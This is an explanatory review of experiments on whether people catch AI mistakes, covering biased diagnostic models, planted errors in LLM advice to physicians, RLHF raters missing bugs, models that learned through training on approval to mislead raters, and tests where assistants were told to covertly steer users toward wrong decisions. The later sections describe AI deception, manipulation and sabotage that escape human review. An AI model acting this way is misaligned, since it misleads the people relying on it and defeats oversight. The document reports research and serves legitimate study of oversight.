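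According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had used. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased model's explanations could in principle have revealed the fault, because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

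Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model with explanations raised this by 4.4 percentage points. The biased model without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations recovered only 2.3 of them, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The true benefit of explanations could be somewhat larger, but still far too small to undo the harm.

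Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, Jabbour and colleagues included a comparison without AI, so their result is good evidence that the biased advice made clinicians worse than they would have been alone. However, that comparison rests on two cases per clinician, and MDedge reports that these always came first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones.

The experiment measured diagnoses, so it can't show why the explanations failed. Some clinicians may have ignored the highlighted areas, and others may have seen that the model was relying on bone but not known what that implied. To use the explanation, a clinician had to recognize that the highlighted feature was irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and then diagnose the patient. The dot-guessers in the experiment by Biermann and colleagues similarly struggled to correct a bias that an explanation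 had revealed.

Explanations can also do harm when they are wrong but convincing. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Students given misleading AI explanations made significantly less accurate diagnoses than a control group given no explanation. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with the control group.

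Experienced doctors may be less vulnerable. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an AI system gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students doing the same task deferred more to the wrong advice. This fits the pattern among the radiologists, but the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were also practising professionals, and biased predictions lowered their accuracy. A doctor can check a written rationale against medical knowledge more easily than a bare prediction or a highlighted patch on an X-ray.

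### Patients whose recovery contradicted the AI

Doctors might be able to learn that an AI system is wrong by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with a total of 223 people who said they worked as doctors. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and then found out whether the patient had recovered.

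The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug did nothing at all, and 70% recovered either way. At the end the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the right answer as

effectiveness = % who recover with the drug − % who recover without it,

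which was 50 for both types of patient in the first experiment and 0 for both in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: average rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: average rating of the drug | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

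The doctors acted on the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, real patients would have died or stayed ill as a result. On average, a doctor withheld a useful drug from about 13 of the 30 patients labelled "lowly sensitive". Based on the difference in recovery rates, about seven of those 13 would have recovered with the drug but not without it (13.3 × 0.5). For the other 30 patients, the same calculation gives fewer than two.

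The doctors seem much more likely to have missed the errors than to have followed the labels reluctantly. Nobody pressed them to follow the labels, and those in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 afterwards. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI significantly affected how they gave out the drug. So a doctor who says they are sceptical of AI may be influenced by it as much as anyone else.

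Vinas and colleagues write that the doctors had the information they needed, which is true in principle, but the doctors' own choices made it hard to use. To judge the drug, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn much from. Doctors who acted on the label therefore missed most of the evidence that could have contradicted it. The same can happen to a doctor who trusts a real system's predictions.

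This excuse is weaker in the second experiment. The average doctor treated about 11 of the "lowly sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated, and roughly 70% of each group recovered. That is reasonable evidence that the drug was useless, yet the doctors gave it an average rating of 47.2 for these patients. They may have considered how many treated patients recovered and forgotten to compare them with the untreated ones.

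Neither experiment had a group without AI labels, so the labels may not explain why doctors believed in a useless drug. Earlier research had found that people tend to credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, with or without AI. The labels do explain the gap between the two types of patient, because the computer gave both types the same chance of recovery. Neither experiment had a group that got the same labels from another source, such as a colleague, so it's unclear whether it mattered that they came from an AI.

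The people guessing the number of dots improved when they learned the true number after each round, which showed them exactly how wrong the algorithm had been. Feedback in medicine is usually less clear and often arrives weeks later. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the label was right. If hospitals rely on doctors to notice a faulty classification from experience, it will probably go unnoticed for a long time.

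### Planted errors in a language model's advice

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI's advice was just a category, a prediction or a label. A language model such as ChatGPT can write a full argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, confident wording may make doctors more likely to accept mistakes, but notes that the experiments it reviewed hadn't tested this directly.

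*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of deliberately wrong AI advice with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o (a 2024 model) as well as ordinary medical resources. Half got the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

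The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three where both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 percentage points on the other three.

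Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. The effect on those who read the bad advice may therefore be larger than the trial measured. Training didn't fully protect these physicians from the bad advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than good advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice. Because the trial scored the diagnosis, a physician who doubted ChatGPT but couldn't think of anything better counts the same as one who never doubted it.

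One experiment tested whether doctors noticed deliberately harmful AI advice in neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions). Hudes describes it in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, citing a 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The researchers gave 225 physicians written cases with AI advice, and in some decisions they steered the advice towards a harmful choice. Physicians made a harmful choice in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the advice was steered and in 2.0% when it was not. Only 2 of the 225 detected the manipulation.

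The 2.0% rate comes from doctors who had sound AI advice, not from doctors working alone. If the sound advice prevented some harmful decisions, the gap between 2.0% and 49.4% overstates the harm that steered advice added compared with having no AI. But the gap is so large that the unaided rate would have to be very high to change the overall conclusion.

The detection figure leaves out physicians who disagreed with the advice, or at least didn't follow it, without realising that anyone had tampered with it. There must have been many of them, because physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. Hotline staff did much the same with wrong risk scores. Recognising a bad recommendation is easier than working out that someone made it bad on purpose. But a doctor who puts bad advice down to an honest mistake will probably keep using the system, and nobody will investigate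 it.

Warnings about specific recommendations might help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

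The group with these extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), a useful gain, although the interval includes quite small effects. Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. If the traffic light produced most of the gain, the other models detected the errors and the physicians acted on their warning. The traffic light would fail when all the models make the same mistake, which seems more likely with a natural error than with one a researcher has inserted into a single model's answer. The trial again had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the cues brought physicians back to the level they would have reached alone.

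### Mistakes doctors would have made anyway

One experiment shows how misleading a result can be without an unaided group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation study in which physicians held consultations with or without diagnostic suggestions on screen. The system also produced suggestions in the unaided consultations but hid them from the physicians, so the researchers could count how often a physician made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its answer.

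The AI's suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations with AI help, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of them (56.9%). In the unaided consultations, the suggestion was hidden from physicians. It was wrong 47 times, and they made a matching mistake in 19 of those cases (40.4%). So perhaps seven in ten of the matching mistakes made with AI help would have happened without it, and automation bias would not explain them. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), though the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.89 to 5.19) is also compatible with a large effect.

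Much of the overlap is probably because these were the system's natural errors, not planted ones. A case that misleads an AI system, perhaps because the symptoms point to a more common disease, will often mislead a doctor too. Researchers who plant errors can choose a wrong answer that few doctors would reach on their own, so most of the doctors who give it must have got it from the AI. But if they choose a tempting wrong answer to make the test realistic, more of the doctors who give it might have done so without the AI. The 49.4% of harmful decisions in the neurocritical-care experiment could therefore reflect more or less influence from the AI, depending on how tempting the harmful options were.

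Doctors can also improve on a bad system. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but the system did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical-care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions, with one of three types of advice from this system.

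Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the advice would have given 31.8%. They must therefore have replaced at least 36% of the bad recommendations with the best treatment (24.5 ÷ 68.2), and more if they also rejected some good ones. Physicians who got less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think the weak recommendations probably prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

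That explanation is plausible, but all three groups in the experiment received some kind of advice. The physicians did much better than the AI alone, so they met the first of Schlicker and colleagues' two standards for oversight. The second standard is that they do at least as well as they would have without the AI, and it is unknown whether they met it.

### Are written cases too unlike a hospital ward?

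One objection is that most of these results come from doctors reading cases on a screen, while a ward has more ways to catch a mistake. A doctor there can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a senior colleague, and a nurse or pharmacist may query a dangerous prescription. The team also has a chance to reverse a bad decision as the patient's condition changes. Vinas and colleagues make part of this objection to their own work, noting that their participants had no patient histories, had only two options and were not told whether the AI had passed any tests. They advise caution about applying the results to real decisions.

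A more realistic 2023 experiment partly supports the objection. In a simulated intensive-care setting, 38 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they managed sepsis with AI recommendations, some of which were unsafe. Most of the doctors promptly rejected the unsafe recommendations, and many asked for senior help. They also looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones. These doctors evidently noticed something was wrong, unlike the mammogram readers who looked less when the AI missed a cancer.

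But the realistic setting may not be the reason. An unsafe treatment recommendation can be wrong in a way any intensive-care doctor would recognise, whereas a mammogram assigned to the wrong category may look only slightly odd. The study was also observational, so it didn't randomly assign doctors to work without AI or to treat the same patients on paper. And the doctors didn't check the advice against traditional clinical sources, though being able to do so is supposed to be one advantage of a real ward.

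Some of a ward's checks, such as asking a senior colleague or ordering another test, usually happen only if the doctor already has a doubt. If only 2 of 225 physicians detect manipulated advice, few will ask for help because they suspect the advice, although more may ask because they find the case difficult. Other checks happen whether or not the doctor has a doubt, such as a pharmacist reviewing every prescription or a second radiologist reading every mammogram. These routine checks could catch mistakes the doctor never noticed, as long as the second person hasn't been misled by the same AI output.

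Written cases also make errors easier to catch in some ways. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes per case, were given the relevant facts, and had no other patients to see. The AI advice was wrong in half of the flawed-advice group's cases, and reviewers may behave differently when errors are rare. Doctors on a ward could therefore be less attentive than doctors reviewing written cases, even if the ward has more safeguards.

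The simulated primary-care consultations fall between the two. Physicians conducted whole consultations instead of reading summaries, and the wrong suggestions may still have influenced some of them, though the evidence is weak. It would be unethical to test this by planting dangerous advice in real patients' care, but hospitals could run more simulations with the usual team present and compare the doctor's first decision with the treatment the patient would finally have received.

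## Paid raters checking language-model answers and code

A paid rater who misses an AI error may help teach it to the next model, because companies train language models on human judgements of their answers. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The company then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

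To see why detection matters here, suppose an answer earns one point whenever a rater approves it. If raters flag a share H of wrong answers and a share F of right ones, a wrong answer earns 1 − H points on average and a right one earns 1 − F. The advantage of being right is therefore

(1 − F) − (1 − H) = H − F.

If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, H equals F and training doesn't favour right answers. If a model's wrong answers become more convincing, H falls and the model gets more points without being correct more often.

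Measuring whether reviewers catch faults requires material whose faults are already known. Researchers have had people write misleading text, had programmers insert bugs into code, and compared a model's wrong answers before and after training. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than those of 2026, so their results for AI helpers are out of date. The results for unaided people may be less outdated, although a stronger model's errors are probably harder to see.

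### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid raters to list every flaw they could find in short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others. The people also wrote deliberately misleading versions, each with a flaw that would be hard to notice, and recorded the flaw.

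Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to eight criticisms written by the model, and could adopt any of them with a click. For the misleading summaries, the results were as follows:

| | Without model criticisms | With model criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

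The criticisms probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Each detection rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain is about 4 to 32 points, assuming the two rates are independent. More than half of the aided raters still missed the flaw. They had no time limit, but they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so some may never have reached the passage that would have exposed it.

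The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, which suggests that raters weren't simply accepting whatever the model proposed. But they made more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones rose too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. The person who had written the misleading summary decided which criticisms were valid, and may not have been impartial.

Raters with help also criticised more of the model-written summaries (78%, compared with 54% for raters working alone) and gave them lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6. These summaries had no planted flaws, so the extra criticisms could have been valid or mistaken. Saunders and colleagues included the misleading summaries to help determine which, and the results suggest that most of the extra criticisms were valid.

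This kind of help only works for flaws the model can describe. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to judge whether an answer was flawed, and found that a model could sometimes identify a flawed answer but not write a useful criticism of it. They found no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models.

### Bugs inserted by hand

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to criticise answers. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had found it in a review. In one example, the bug replaced several separate empty lists with several references to the same list, so a change to one would appear in all of them.

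The contractors were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. This made the bugs subtler and should have put AI critics at a disadvantage compared with people. CriticGPT had an advantage because OpenAI had trained it largely on bugs of this kind. But ordinary ChatGPT, which had no such training, also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers.

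Those reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors then compared the reviews. They had the description of the bug but didn't know who or what had written each review.

| Reviewer | Real problems found | False problems and nitpicks | How often raters preferred it to a contractor's review (natural bugs) |
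|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest | |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most | 62.8% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

On the inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's reviews to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. A rater may also like a review for its style, so these preferences aren't detection rates.

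OpenAI says in its summary of the research that people using CriticGPT write more comprehensive reviews than people alone and invent fewer bugs than the model alone. Both claims are correct, but each compares the human-model team with whichever of the two does worse on that measure. The team's reviews weren't more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, and they didn't contain fewer false claims than those of a contractor working alone.

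This is probably because of how the teams worked. The contractor started from a review CriticGPT had already written, and commonly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often. So the contractor was mostly filtering the model's claims, which removes false ones but does little to find what the model missed.

That filtering is still useful. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT's reviews longer or shorter, and found that longer reviews caught more bugs but also contained more false claims, as happens when a reviewer lowers the threshold for objecting. For the same share of bugs caught, the teams of people and CriticGPT made fewer false claims than the model alone at any setting, so the people had helped separate real problems from imaginary ones.

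The experiment can't show how often these reviewers would reject good code, because both test sets contained only code with known bugs. Every false claim therefore described an imaginary problem in a program that also had a real one. A reviewer inclined to invent bugs might do more damage on sound code.

### When the critic's help is harder to score

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't about code. When CriticGPT raised a problem, a person read the criticism and reviewed the answer again. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters re-checked "flawless" answers without seeing any criticism, they lowered the ratings of 6% of the answers by a similar amount.

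This suggests that raters had passed many faulty answers and that training had probably rewarded some of them. But the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had raised a problem, so that selection may explain some of the gap. There were also no planted faults to check the criticisms against, so a second rater could have agreed with a criticism that was persuasive but wrong.

McAleese and colleagues ran one test with an objective answer, and CriticGPT's help made no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The researchers had needed many attempts to get ChatGPT to solve these problems correctly, while the critic got only one attempt at each review and often couldn't spot the mistake. The researchers used an early version of the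 critic, and a current model might well do better. But the result shows that a tool that helps people list more problems in one setting can fail to help them judge correctness in another.

### Errors that became harder to see after training

In both OpenAI experiments, someone had to create the hidden flaws. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, instead tested whether training on human approval would make a model's errors harder to catch. They trained small models of about 7 billion parameters each and had people judge outputs from before and after this training.

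One task was answering questions about long passages. Thirty-five raters, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, saw a passage, a question, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, which was programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Raters gave their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

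For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human ratings of answers to the same kind of question and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest available tests. Raters in a pilot had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. Passing the two tests correlated with raters' verdicts (r = 0.59) nearly as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (r = 0.63).

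| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from the same task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose by 24.1 and 23.5 percentage points on the reading task and by 18.3 percentage points on programming. In one reading condition, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

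Approval could also rise because a model has improved, so Wen and colleagues measured correctness independently of the raters. For the reading questions they used the verdict of three to five people with no time limit, and for the programs they used an average of 34 tests each. By these standards the models barely improved. The researchers also calculated the approval rates for wrong outputs only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so the later figures couldn't look worse just because the remaining errors were on harder questions. No rater saw the same question twice or knew which version had produced an output.

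The results also suggest that raters became worse at telling correct work from incorrect work, not just more willing to approve. On programming, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and wrong judgements by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all of the additional approvals must have gone to wrong programs. The detection rate would then have fallen while the false-alarm rate barely changed, which means a lower d′. A shift in threshold alone would also have raised approval of correct programs.

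The raters don't seem to have just become careless. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The evidence from the reading task is weaker, because raters used the full three minutes for both versions, so time spent couldn't show a difference in effort. But the effect was widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the condition, making more mistakes with the trained model.

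Wen and colleagues examined the outputs and judged that the trained models argued for wrong answers more coherently and wrote wrong programs that were harder to follow. Raters also became more confident, and on the reading questions they more often approved a wrong answer with 100% confidence. When the researchers instead trained models on true correctness, the models improved at the task and misled raters far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to be responsible rather than reinforcement learning in general.

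### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Their critique focuses on the reading task.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the software cut each one off after roughly 480. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and estimate that in 86% to 88% of cases they didn't contain enough information to determine the right answer. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model couldn't check it because it didn't see the passage. This left little for training to reward except persuasive argument.

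Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while correctness fell. They then repeated the training with the general-preference reward, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning prompt but shortened the passages again, the model learned little, though its correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore seem to explain most of the failure to learn, but not the whole difference between the two sets of results.

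According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters also lack the time to check long texts. That is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model's information, although the raters in the study could look at the passage. It doesn't explain why the language model should see so little of the text it is answering questions about. A company that wanted a useful model would surely fix this.

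The critique is limited too, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The software cut off a smaller share of the programming problems, about 30% to 35%. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they object to treating this experiment as evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

The human data are still informative for measuring reviewers, because people approved many more of the second model's wrong answers, regardless of what had gone wrong in its training. But the claim that ordinary training would produce such a model now has much weaker support.

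### Whether help improves judgement or only confidence

Later studies have compared different kinds of AI help for people who check text, with mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several on raters who judged whether sentences were factually correct. Giving raters search results and selected evidence raised their average accuracy to 73.3%, which was statistically significantly higher than with no help (p = 0.023). Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence to the evidence did not significantly improve accuracy, and raters who saw a debate did significantly worse than those who saw only search results and evidence.

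One possible explanation is that verdicts and arguments help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Evidence, by contrast, gives raters something to check. This resembles the pattern among the hotline staff, who could look at the original records. Having something to check may also explain why CriticGPT helped people list bugs, since each of its comments pointed to a particular piece of code that the contractor could examine.

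In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal content online had to choose which legal provision it broke. Some got conventional AI help with an explanation, and others got "evaluative" help, which usually means evidence for and against the options instead of a recommendation. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the correct provision were about 11 times as high with evaluative help as with conventional help (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 27.7). For example, if 30% of people had chosen correctly with conventional help, an odds ratio of 11 would mean about 82% with evaluative help.

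That is a very large effect, though the wide interval leaves its size uncertain. The comparison is also between two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that either is better than no help. People did much worse when the AI's error was a near miss than when it was clearly out of scope, just as the experts in the EduPanel study caught fewer of the smaller scoring errors.

Raters may judge by appearances when they have nothing to check. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A longer, better-written critique could therefore make raters more confident without making them more accurate. An experiment has to measure accuracy and confidence separately to detect this.

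### Planted, natural and training-induced errors

Planted errors are the easiest to score. Contractors in McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT study agreed far more often on whether a review had found a specified bug than on whether one review was better than another. But the person who inserts a bug decides how hard it is to find. In this study, the inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more severe on average.

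That doesn't mean natural bugs are generally easy to catch, because the study included only natural bugs that an earlier rater had already noticed. A detection rate on such a set tends to overestimate the rate for all natural errors. The re-check of "flawless" answers finds some of the missing bugs, but only those that CriticGPT could find and a second person would accept.

Practice on planted errors can also fail to carry over to natural ones. Before the researchers added a search step to lengthen its reviews, CriticGPT's performance relative to ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Human reviewers trained on a fixed set of planted errors might develop the same habit.

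Training-induced errors are also difficult because they can change in response to the checking. Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the detector was little better than guessing. Perhaps there was less to detect, since a model that can't solve a problem may have no internal sign that its answer is wrong. Whatever the reason, success on deliberately created faults was poor evidence of how well the detector would work on errors that arose from RLHF.

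Human raters may therefore need to be tested again on a model that has been trained on human approval. Otherwise, a company could measure a respectable detection rate on the old model's errors and rely on it for a new model whose errors the same people miss more often.

### Would experts do better?

Some of these jobs paid well or took a long time. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct reading judgement and $1.50 for each wrong one, which comes to $30 to $60 an hour for someone who did the three-minute tasks without a break. The CriticGPT reviewers spent close to an hour on each piece of code.

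On the reading task, the raters lacked time more than expertise. A 5,000-token passage is under 4,000 words, which few people can read properly in three minutes, so the raters had to rely on the model's argument. The reference answers came from human evaluators who had no time limit. Experts might therefore do as badly as these raters under the same limit, and amateurs might do well without it.

Expertise matters more for code. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse than the AI mainly because they made fewer comments, then because they lacked specialised knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and finally because some of the bugs were very hard. The researchers accept that some people could surely have outperformed their models. But a specialist who stops after finding one or two problems would still miss others.

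Dong and colleagues provide some evidence on experts, though from a different task. The teachers and other specialists who checked EduPanel's scores caught 51% of the planted scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, so expertise evidently didn't make the errors obvious. The difference between the two rates may not mean much, because the test had few errors of either kind.

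In other ways the raters had it easier than many experts. Judging the output was their whole job, and they saw short, self-contained pieces of work. McAleese and colleagues point out that real bugs can be spread across many lines and that their test didn't include programs with several files, which developers supervising AI agents constantly deal with. Wen and colleagues suggest repeating their test with more and less capable raters. If the new test also gave the same wrong answers to hurried and unhurried raters at each skill level, it would show whether a company should spend its money on better raters or on more time for the ones it has.

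## A language model told to steer its user towards a wrong decision

The models that misled raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had become more convincing through training, and nobody had told them to deceive. For the human decision sabotage test in *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024), however, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told an AI assistant to bring its user to a wrong decision without appearing suspicious. Following that instruction is sabotage, meaning deliberate, concealed action that makes the work reach a wrong or harmful result.

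### Business decisions with a dishonest assistant

Participants made fictional business decisions based on more information than they could absorb without an AI assistant's help. In the control condition, the assistant didn't try to influence them. In the others, it pushed for an incorrect decision, more aggressively in some conditions than in others. The researchers counted how often participants decided correctly and asked them to rate how suspicious they found the assistant's behaviour.

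Participants with the most aggressive assistant were less likely to decide correctly, but more suspicious that it was trying to influence them. The subtler assistants had no statistically significant effect on decisions. Anthropic calls the experiment small-scale, so it may have been too small to detect a modest effect from subtle steering. The suite's demonstrations used Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of 2026.

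Influence and suspicion probably rose together because participants could check the advice against the information they had. An assistant that argues harder for a wrong answer has to make more claims that a careful reader could find to be false. Many participants noticed the sabotage attempt or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others seemed to accept the advice without scepticism. Anthropic concludes that the wrong decisions don't prove the model was a skilled manipulator, because apathy or excessive trust could explain them. The remedy depends on the cause, because more time or a stronger incentive to check the advice would help people who didn't check it, but not people who did and were still fooled.

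### Why the test needs both measures

Counting only wrong decisions would make clumsy sabotage look as dangerous as subtle sabotage. A manager who makes a bad decision but thinks the assistant behaved oddly may report the behavior, and the company can then review the decision or stop using the assistant. Suspicion ratings alone could make an assistant that made no real attempt at sabotage look very stealthy, because it would arouse little suspicion. The worrying result would be more wrong decisions without more suspicion, and no assistant in this experiment clearly produced it.

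Both measures need the control group for comparison. The control group's suspicion ratings work like a false-alarm rate. They also show how much suspicion the question itself creates, since people may become suspicious of an assistant only when asked about it.

Group averages still may not show which participants were protected. If half of them check the advice and catch the sabotage, average suspicion rises, but the sabotage may still work on the other half.

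### When nobody asks about suspicion

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) found much less sign of a trade-off. In the study, 233 people considered hypothetical problems about money, such as which product to buy, or about emotions, such as how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants: a neutral one, one with a hidden objective, or one with a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics.

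| | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(For the money problems, the paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden objective. That would reduce the gap between them from 33.1 percentage points to 26.5.)

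The hidden objective alone changed many decisions, and adding tactics didn't change more. Most participants called the steering assistants helpful. The tactics may have made the assistant easier to notice on the money problems, but each group had only about 39 people, so 13.2% and 28.9% are roughly 5 and 11 people, a difference that chance could produce.

These percentages probably understate how many participants suspected an ulterior motive, because Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about it and counted only people who brought it up. Participants also probably had less to check the advice against than those in Anthropic's test. As in several of the experiments on doctors, no group decided without AI, so the gap between the groups may overstate the harm.

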